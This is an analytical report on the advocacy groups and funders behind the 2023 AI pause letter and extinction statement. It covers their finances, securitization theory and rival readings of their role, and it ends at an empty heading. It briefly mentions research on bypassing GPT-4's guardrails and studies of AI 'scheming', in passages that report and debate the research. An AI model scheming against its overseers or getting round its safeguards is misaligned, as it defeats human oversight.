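# Advocacy organizations and funders behind the 2023 AI extinction statements

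## The 2023 statements, the organizations behind them and the idea of a securitizing move

In March and May 2023, two American nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) that drew replies from governments on both sides of the Atlantic. The Future of Life Institute, the older of the two, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety followed with a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Each wrote its own text, collected signatures from well-known scientists and business people, and advised officials that year. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that distributes the fortune of a Facebook co-founder, had funded both.

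### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause. If the companies would not agree to one quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols so that new systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm that AI causes, and fund safety research.

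Extinction was only one of the worries behind this pause letter. The institute's staff asked about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and the loss of control over civilization. They cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that escape human control, but also a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models already in use. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute narrowed the request. The pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. A limit on the computation used in a training run could serve as a working test of "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute also conceded that the governance measures on its list would take longer than six months.

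Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), headed the list of signatories. He was followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and then by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 and its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives more than 33,000, so the final total is uncertain by a thousand or two.

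The Center for AI Safety published the twenty-two-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which this report calls the extinction statement, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center explained in a short preamble that it published the statement because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that each person holds the view, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A scientist who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of signatories removes some of that fear.

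Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio came first among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, Bill Gates and the singer Grimes. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center noted that no leader of Meta had signed. The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

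Reporters noticed at once that the sentence committed no one to much. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that it left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do so. That brevity probably explains much of the difference between the two lists of signatories, though Bengio and Russell signed both. All three company heads signed the center's statement, which asked nothing in particular of the laboratories, but none of them appears among the prominent signatories the institute chose to display after asking the laboratories for a sacrifice.

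### Two advocacy organizations and a funder

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The same five made up its board in 2023. The institute says its purpose is to steer transformative technology toward benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it has campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as on AI. Its annual report for 2023 lists 21 staff and spending of $16.3 million. About 61 percent of that spending went to grants, $3.2 million to education and outreach, and $2.2 million to policy work.

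One donor transformed the institute's finances. Musk had paid for its first program of research grants soon after it opened, but in 2020 it took in less than half a million dollars. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made what the institute calls a large and unconditional donation. The tax returns that the newsroom ProPublica republishes under *Future Of Life Institute* show contributions of $670.5 million for that year. The institute says the gift helps guarantee its independence, and the figures support this in one respect, since it could spend far more in 2023 than it raised. (Sources differ on how much it raised: about $625,000 according to the annual report, $4.7 million according to the tax return.) Open Philanthropy gave much less, some $1.9 million by 2022 according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry.

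The institute also funded other groups that worried about AI. Its 2023 grants included $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of social media companies. The larger grant was partly to support "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community" (x-risk is short for existential risk). Advocacy groups on most subjects try to agree on a message, though readers who suspect a coordinated campaign will see the phrase as an admission of one. It is unclear from the grant record what the money bought.

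Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022 to reduce what they call societal-scale risks from AI through research, the training and support of other researchers, and advocacy. The center was small when it first drew international news coverage. Its 2022 tax return, reproduced on the website Intellispect, names three officers: Hendrycks, who worked full time for $119,465, and two others who worked five hours a week without pay. Most of the projects that the Center for AI Safety (2023) described in its year-end newsletter were unrelated to petitions. Its researchers had found ways to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and rival models. The center had also lent computing power to about 200 researchers and paid a dozen philosophers to work on AI safety for seven months.

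Open Philanthropy was far larger than either. It grew out of a partnership that began in 2011 between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger started the joint project as GiveWell Labs. According to the EA Forum, they renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and GiveWell (2017) says it became independent in June 2017. Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) reports that it had about 110 staff and gave away more than $750 million a year. Most of its twelve programs had no connection with AI and funded work such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing. Berger adds that the staff recommend grants, while Tuna and Moskovitz decide how their money is spent. In November 2025 the organization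 changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025).

Three Open Philanthropy grants to the Center for AI Safety bear directly on the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy first recommended $5.16 million, then another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the statement (Good Ventures 2023). In October it added a $1.87 million "exit grant", enough to run the center for about a year (Open Philanthropy 2023). The grants totaled roughly $11 million, a large sum for so young an organization. All three were for general support, which the recipient can spend as it chooses, so they are no evidence that Open Philanthropy commissioned the statement. The exit grant also suggests that Open Philanthropy did not see the statement as the first stage of a long campaign, since a funder with such a plan would not usually end its support five months later. Still, Berger claimed some credit for Open Philanthropy,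 listing the statement in his review of the year among developments in which its funding had played a part, "sometimes modest".

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI owes much to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. The movement took its name in 2011 in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had been asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. At first its members mostly compared ways of helping the very poor. Open Philanthropy's staff similarly compare whole causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. Part of the movement applied this reasoning to the distant future. If humanity died out, everyone who might have lived later would never exist, so even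 a slightly lower probability of extinction would be worth a great deal. The argument depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, and on probabilities that nobody can measure. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less informative for such goals and that its staff rely more on judgment. Karnofsky, who counted himself an effective altruist, warned in 2022 against embracing the movement's core ideas "without limits or reservations".

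### What a securitizing move is

Scholars of international relations have a vocabulary for warnings like these. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the central text of the Copenhagen School. It argues that an issue becomes a matter of security only when somebody presents it as one and others agree, a process it calls securitization.

Rita Floyd's *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* reconstructs the typical sequence of securitization. A securitizing actor declares that something valued will not survive unless people take urgent action. The thing under threat is the referent object, and it must have "a legitimate claim to survival". The declaration is a securitizing move, which an audience then accepts or rejects. If the audience accepts it, exceptional measures that break the normal rules of politics can follow,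 such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of rights.

A warning can be true and still be a securitizing move. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that the theory concerns whether a portrayal of danger persuades people, not whether the danger is real. A warning about an asteroid on course for Earth would also be a securitizing move. The theory still gives reason for caution, because a government that has persuaded its citizens of a mortal threat can use their fear to justify authoritarian measures.

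The referent object of the extinction statement is humanity, since only a species can go extinct. In most cases that securitization scholars have studied, the referent object is a state or a nation. Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for larger claims, in which one overarching danger, up to a threat to all of humanity, connects many smaller security concerns. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of claim in twenty-five American texts about AI. Technical and scientific organizations mostly wrote of a threat to humanity, while government departments wrote of national security. Twenty-five texts from one country are weak evidence for a general rule, but the distinction matters in practice. An official who sees a danger to humanity has a reason to cooperate with rival powers, while one who sees a danger to the nation may respond by trying to build the technology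 before a rival does.

It is less obvious who the securitizing actor was. The Center for AI Safety wrote and hosted the statement, but hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the center, and readers took notice because Hinton, Bengio and Altman had signed. It seems most accurate to treat the center and the signatories as acting together. None of them could order an emergency measure, so some theorists would rather describe such bodies as requesting securitization from a government. Oddly, the signatories also included several company heads who, on the statement's own premises, would be what Floyd calls "threateners", those at the source of a danger.

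Theorists disagree about who counts as the audience. In 2003 Wæver defined it as whoever has to be convinced for the move to succeed. That might be the citizens of a democracy, but it varies with the political system and the issue. For the extinction statement it would mean governments above all, together with the voters and officials on whom they depend. Floyd prefers the everyday meaning of audience, the people a speaker addresses. Wæver had earlier described security talk as partly a threat and partly a promise, and Floyd infers that it addresses both those who cause the danger, whom it warns off, and those in danger, whom it promises to protect. On her account their agreement is not strictly necessary. She notes that during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, people in the affected parts of West Africa strongly opposed emergency measures meant to save them. The extinction statement names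 no addressee, and "global priority" does not specify whose priority it should be. It may have been meant partly for officials, since DW reported that its publication was timed to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden on trade and technology.

The extinction statement contains no exceptional measures. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war somewhat suggests them, because governments have met both dangers with drastic steps, from lockdowns to extreme secrecy, though also with vaccines, treaties and inspections. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threat-based and risk-based securitization. In threat-based securitization, the speaker points to a direct and existential danger, often with an identifiable enemy, and asks for extraordinary action. In risk-based securitization, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for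 precaution and wider margins of safety. The word "extinction" in the statement is threat-based language, while "mitigating" and "risk" are risk-based. Hendrycks's remarks in the press release about putting guardrails in place and setting up institutions are also closer to risk-based securitization.

The pause letter comes closer to the classic pattern, because a government moratorium on a legal line of business would be an exceptional measure by most standards. The institute took care to make it sound less exceptional by listing other technologies that society had halted, including human cloning and human germline modification. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had suspended certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

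The theory sets a demanding test for whether either move succeeded. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", and acceptance may rest on coercion as well as consent. For them, full success also requires emergency action and a break with established rules. The center reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised that his government was looking "very carefully" at the matter, and that the president of the European Commission had quoted the whole sentence in her State of the Union address. The institute could point to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 governments jointly acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Both organizations had an interest in presenting their year as a success, but these events were public and could be checked.

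The governments' next actions were milder than their words. None imposed the moratorium that the institute had asked for. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found mainly the language of risk and regulation in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, with AI presented as a problem to manage in advance. Officials had come to treat extinction as a respectable subject for policy but had not accepted it as an emergency. In the terms of the theory, the 2023 statements were securitizing moves that got a hearing but achieved only part of what a successful securitization requires.

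### The question in dispute

The record of who published what is largely settled, but people disagree about what these organizations were doing when they published it and whether their involvement made the warning more or less believable. A few hundred signatures under one sentence can show the public that many qualified people share a worry, which scattered interviews cannot. But if the same donors paid the organizers and also supported many of the experts, the signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Berger acknowledged in March 2024 that critics had accused Open Philanthropy of undue influence over the debate. He replied that its grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophe is and how to prevent it. Such disagreement would count against the existence of a party line, but Berger had a strong reason to deny that there was one.

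There are three views of the organizations' role in the statements. The first is that they gave scientists who were already worried a way to say so together. The second is that wealthy funders and people committed to a particular ideology orchestrated the alarm, and that it did not reflect the independent judgment of experts. The third is that this was ordinary advocacy, in which groups with a cause, some money and a list of respected names press governments to act, much as environmental and arms-control campaigners have done for decades.

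## The first view: the organizations let experts speak together

People who hold the first view believe that many AI researchers already feared the most severe risks, and that the Center for AI Safety gave them an occasion to say so together. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, which summarizes what the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times, describes the extinction statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had shared their concerns only in private. The vagueness that reporters noticed was deliberate, because Hendrycks kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

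### How a public list can end a silence

To judge the center's aim of creating common knowledge, suppose that ten researchers each privately think AI could end in catastrophe but believe the other nine find the idea ridiculous. A researcher who spoke up alone would lose some standing and perhaps a grant, but any of the ten would gladly speak if three or four colleagues did too. So nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as proof that no one else agrees.

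When ten worried researchers sign one public page, each can see that the other nine are worried and that they can see the list too. Telling them one at a time is not quite enough, because a researcher who privately learns that all ten are worried does not know whether the others have learned it as well. They may still think they are alone and fail to support her if she speaks. An organizer who collects the names in private and publishes them together also spares everyone from having to go first.

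The example assumes that people risk something by speaking up, and some evidence suggests that they did. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with people in and around AI safety, mostly from 2016 to 2021. One computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on the subject, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

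Making a worry common knowledge is still a modest achievement. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, claimed more in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". A list of signatories cannot show this, because it leaves out the people who would not sign. If the ten researchers belonged to a field of a hundred, the other ninety might be frightened, indifferent or opposed, and only a survey could establish which. Signing together would also make the ten researchers' worry common knowledge even if all ten were wrong.

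### Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community

If the first view is right, the organizations were helping a body of experts advise governments, and political scientists have a model of how such bodies work. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about causes that let them explain how a policy would lead to a result, and standards for testing claims in their field. They also have a common policy enterprise, by which Haas meant practices that they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they believe human welfare will improve as a result.

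The members can come from any discipline, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research looked only at groups of scientists. They are also a narrower group than a profession. Economists as a whole form a profession, in Haas's example, while the followers of Keynes might form an epistemic community because they share goals as well as methods. Machine learning and AI safety are related in roughly the same way. (Rita Floyd treats the epistemic community as only one of several roles that a body can play in security politics.)

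Haas thought that officials consult such communities when they are uncertain, and often only after a shock has disrupted their habits. In this case, the shock was plausibly ChatGPT and GPT-4. He added that experts can also create a shock themselves when their findings reach the news and put pressure on policymakers and the public at once, which is roughly what the center hoped to do.

It is harder to say whether the signatories had the right kind of expertise. Hinton and Bengio are among the most recognized computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety also sorted its list into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" so readers could separate technical knowledge from fame, though it counted Hassabis and Amodei, who run companies, among the scientists. But knowing how to build a neural network is different from knowing how likely one is to end humanity. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy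 wrote in 2016, in a passage that Taillandier and colleagues quote, that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy then funded much of the work to create such a field.

Shared values are the criterion that AI safety researchers meet most easily. They want to prevent a catastrophe, and many give great weight to people who do not yet exist. Some held these values before they accepted the arguments for AI safety. Taillandier and colleagues spoke to a graduate student who had resisted those arguments because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which deals with the moral importance of future people. Haas allowed for such motives, but he expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence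 undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Somebody who joined for ethical reasons might be slower to withdraw.

The experts' beliefs about causes vary more than the statement's single sentence suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to reason for themselves as far as possible rather than defer to others, and they were more divided on fundamental questions than an outsider might infer. Such division need not disqualify them. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were really several factions with common rivals, and their ideas still spread to other governments. Haas did, however, expect experts to explain how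 things work and what would follow from a given action, which the extinction statement does not do. He explicitly contrasted such explanations with guesses about the probability of single events.

The common policy enterprise exists only at a general level. Most AI safety researchers want more safety research and more caution, but they disagree about regulation and, judging by the different lists of signatories, about a pause. In ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, the doctoral researcher Matthew Macines argues that expected-value reasoning is enough to make governments assume that the worried researchers are broadly correct. But that reasoning doesn't settle which of the researchers' competing recommendations governments should adopt.

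The last requirement concerns the tests members use to judge one another's claims. Peter Haas set a low bar. He required only that a community have internal criteria, and he doubted that outsiders could always evaluate them. Ernst Haas, another political scientist, wanted such communities to submit their beliefs to tests that outsiders would accept. The second standard seems more appropriate for researchers who ask governments to act on their word, and the field's critics have pressed hardest on this point.

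### A community that trains its own experts

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) made the main scholarly case against the first view in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They too call AI safety an epistemic community, but they define the term by shared values and methods of producing knowledge, without Haas's requirement of recognized expertise. Their study is an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works. They began in 2022 by studying the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, then examined four kinds of activity through which the community grows and produces its ideas.

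One activity is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. The website 80,000 Hours, for example, lists jobs by the problem they might help solve, and ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Another is forecasting, in which members try to estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and how badly things might then go. Members also write research papers and post many of them on the forums without peer review. Finally, there are prize competitions. Nick Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI, but FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay.

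Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and reads the forums' research in the evenings. The student eventually becomes one of the experts whom journalists and officials consult. If many of the signatories had followed this path, the ten researchers in the earlier example would not have become worried independently, and their signatures would be weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. The Center for AI Safety openly does this kind of work, which it calls "field-building".

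In her interviews, Ahmed expresses sharper doubts about how the community checks its claims. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she described people whose sense of urgency led them to build very quickly on each other's unreviewed posts. She also said that the field defines safety so loosely that its members can hardly point to measurable signs that they have made a system safer. Speaking to Justin Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she complained that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other, "Let's just not mention that this is related to EA" (effective altruism). Later, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she noted that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential figures in AI came from AI safety, which could lead a newcomer to mistake their views for the consensus.

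These are serious criticisms, but they apply more directly to the organizers than to everyone who signed. The study describes how a community recruits, but it does not establish how many of the signatories were recruited that way. Several of the most prominent had made their names in AI long before the community existed, and whether they took their concern from it may differ from person to person. The study also shares a weakness with the community, in that both seem to rely on venues built by people whose opinions were unwelcome elsewhere. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, partly because mainstream reviewers had found such work too negative about the community.

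Ahmed's interviews also lend some support to the first view. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists. Above all, she told Overthink, they seemed to want a community where they would be taken seriously and could discuss these ideas without stigma. The center said its statement was meant to overcome a very similar difficulty.

### Insularity and the growth of academic AI safety

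The argument about closed circles has continued since. The Transformer article appeared in late 2025 in a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also the field's best-known funder. The article describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, houses and sometimes beds in a few neighborhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, one of the field's main places of discussion, must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on the subject professionally. When Krueger asked colleagues outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

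Members of the field answer that they are in a hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. This is a fair defense of posting early, as most machine learning researchers now do, but a weaker one of relying on friends to find the mistakes. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" by AI systems could repeat the errors of scientists who, about fifty years ago, thought they had taught apes language. The team accepts that scheming is a real risk but worries that a small, overlapping group of authors, already convinced of the danger, will read too much into ambiguous behavior.

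Publication records show a similar separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination, collaborate mostly within their own fields, with few links between the two. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed's concern about an intellectual monoculture and proposes a code of practice that would require researchers to document their methods and share their materials publicly, so that people outside the community could check and challenge the results.

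Meanwhile, academic interest in AI safety has grown considerably. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. The growth has brought in people with no ties to the original circle, but not always outside money. MATS itself depends on donors close to effective altruism. Most of the growth came after the 2023 statements, so it cannot show that the field was open when the center was collecting signatures. The statements may have caused some of it. If stigma had kept academics away, a public list headed by Hinton and Bengio would have made the subject safer to study, but the success of ChatGPT could explain the growth just as well.

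## The second view: funders and ideologues orchestrated the alarm

People who hold the second view think the organizations largely produced the alarm they claimed to report. The most plausible version of this charge does not require anyone to have lied. In this version, a few very rich donors adopted a philosophy that most people do not share, and paid for institutes, fellowships and research posts for those who accepted it. The institutes then presented these people's fears to governments and the press as scientific judgment, while researchers with other worries had no comparable funder. AI executives signed the statements because the message suited them.

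Critics disagree about who was responsible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims. They also note that some critics see the whole discussion as a political maneuver. These critics blame longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, along with enthusiasts for human enhancement and faster technological progress. Others blame the AI companies. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses the companies of wanting regulation, while others accuse them of trying to escape it, so evidence for one accusation can count against another.

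### A small movement with a great deal of money

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that ideologues orchestrated the alarm. Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team after she wrote about the dangers of ever-larger language models. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say the people in this "bundle" hope that technology will let humanity outgrow its biology and spread through space, and that many fear a badly designed superhuman machine will kill everyone first.

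Torres quantified the longtermist case for preventing extinction in a public conversation with Gebru, a transcript of which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* By one estimate, 10^58 people could live in the reachable universe, while about 1.3 billion people now live in poverty. If the first figure is right, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 saves 10^18 lives on average, hundreds of millions of times the number of people now in poverty. Gebru called the outlook a "secular religion" that suits billionaires, since its believers never tell them to give up their fortunes for people who already exist.

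Gebru and Torres argue that people with these beliefs financed both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level ability at most tasks) and the groups that warn about it. On this view, the warning was a fringe opinion before it was funded, and its evidence was too weak to have persuaded governments without that money. If all of this is true, officials in 2023 were responding to a movement's wealth rather than to a scientific finding.

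The money is the best-documented part of the argument. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres name Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin and several other current or former billionaires, who have together given the bundle tens of billions of dollars. Those four all helped to pay for the organizations behind the 2023 statements or for the wider network. But the list also includes Andreessen, and Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, dismissed killer machines as something out of the movies. A movement that includes him can hardly have had a single alarm to raise. (Bareis and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they credit Andreessen with helping to move extinction risk to the center of American policymaking.)

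Gebru and Torres reply that the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reconstructs Torres's reasoning, though Häggström, a mathematician, sides mostly with AI safety. In his reconstruction, people who now want to slow AI down will join the race as soon as they think they know how to make it safe. That may well be true of some of them, but the argument explains the drive to build AGI better than it explains a campaign to pause it.

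Gebru and her co-authors on the language-model paper that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cited soon objected to the pause letter. They wrote in a statement that they were "not surprised" that it came from a longtermist organization, but were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed it (quoted in Axbom 2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter set out a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, though Buterin had since given far more.

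AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, makes a more careful version of the argument. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter but object to how longtermists weigh them. They argue that a coin toss can be repeated to find the probability of heads, but the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from expert opinion. If that estimate is multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future lives, the result outweighs any violation of rights today. The calculation also seems neutral, because nobody favors extinction, and they believe this attracts politicians who would rather not argue about who gains and who loses from AI. Their evidence of influence includes a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's program placed with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. The placement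 shows that the movement had access but not what the fellow did with it.

The ideological version would be much weaker if leading signatories had come to their fears without the movement's money or arguments, or if people who reject longtermism had reached the same conclusion. Häggström thinks they easily could. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years doesn't need to consider trillions of unborn people, because she and her family would be among the dead. Torres recalled in the Truthdig conversation what a "huge struggle" it had once been to convince people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which is also awkward for this version, because if money could buy their agreement, it should not have taken years. Gebru traces Bengio's change of mind to a talk with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but that would be persuasion, which critics of the movement also practise.

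### What AI companies stood to gain

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out the commercial version of this view in Undark after the extinction statement appeared. He counted some of the signatories as friends and thought most of them were genuinely concerned, but he asked why the people building and profiting from AI were leading the call. He suggested two reasons. The first is that worrying about a hypothetical catastrophe costs companies little. Calo expected them to respond with "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, whereas correcting biased systems or dealing with lost jobs takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. The second is that AI seems more important if people believe it could end humanity. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, because businesses fear falling behind and governments fear China.

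The marketing claim is the weaker of the two. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* observes that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is close, and that this promise already influences debates about AI's effects on society. A company can gain that influence by promising extraordinary benefits, without telling customers that its product might kill them.

Other critics think the companies wanted a particular kind of regulation. *AI Risks*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that the rules favored by Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

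The argument is that executives promoted talk of extinction because they understood that it makes AI look valuable, makes its present faults look small and invites rules that only large companies can afford. These benefits alone do not establish the executives' motive. A smoke alarm manufacturer profits from warnings about fire, but fires are real and the manufacturer may sincerely want to prevent them.

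The theory also risks fitting anything the companies do. Schneier and Sanders report that American companies pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt general-purpose AI from the tightest rules. If support for regulation proves that a company wants to shut out rivals, and opposition proves that it wants to avoid costs, then no behavior could count against the charge. A fair test would specify in advance which rules help the market leaders and then check whether the leaders backed them. If they fought such a rule, that would weaken the capture claim but not the marketing claim. Evidence that executives had voiced the same fears before they had anything to sell would weaken both. The pause letter is hard for the commercial version to explain, because the institute asked the leading companies to stop the work they hoped to profit from.

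Some critics combine the commercial and ideological versions. Alice Crary's *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026) describes philanthropy around AGI as reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale, with longtermism as its main ideological instrument. Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermism might suit a company well because worrying about extinction does not put its quarterly results at risk. Profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not.

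### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's libertarian version comes from a 1983 economic model. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle argued that businesses often seek regulation because it protects them. Lee explains the title in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, wanted a ban on legal Sunday sales because it would remove their competition that day. Their profits alone might not have persuaded a legislature. Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and they provided a moral case that the bootleggers could not.

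In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Andreessen told the story with Prohibition in place of Sunday closing. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI is a menace, and the bootleggers are executives who would get rich if regulation shielded them from competitors. His investment firm, a16z, later applied the model to advocacy groups. *The Precautionary Empire* describes groups that use doomsday scenarios to shape legislation, funded by philanthropic networks and older corporations that often have an interest in slowing competitors down.

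The argument is that sincere believers ask for rules, and the established companies that stand to gain from those rules, or their allies, help them. The resulting rules would therefore protect the companies and not the public. Evidence against this would include strong opposition to the rules from the companies cast as bootleggers, exemptions for small developers, or donors with no stake in the established firms. To prove the charge against a particular group, a16z would have to show which of the group's donors had which interests.

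In Yandle's model, the Baptists are sincere and do not need to have met a bootlegger. The model helps explain how a law gets passed, but it is not evidence about whether alcohol is harmful. Andreessen wanted a stronger conclusion, so he also questioned the believers' motives, which he said he would not normally do. His own motives can be questioned too, since his firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt.

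### The argument from distraction

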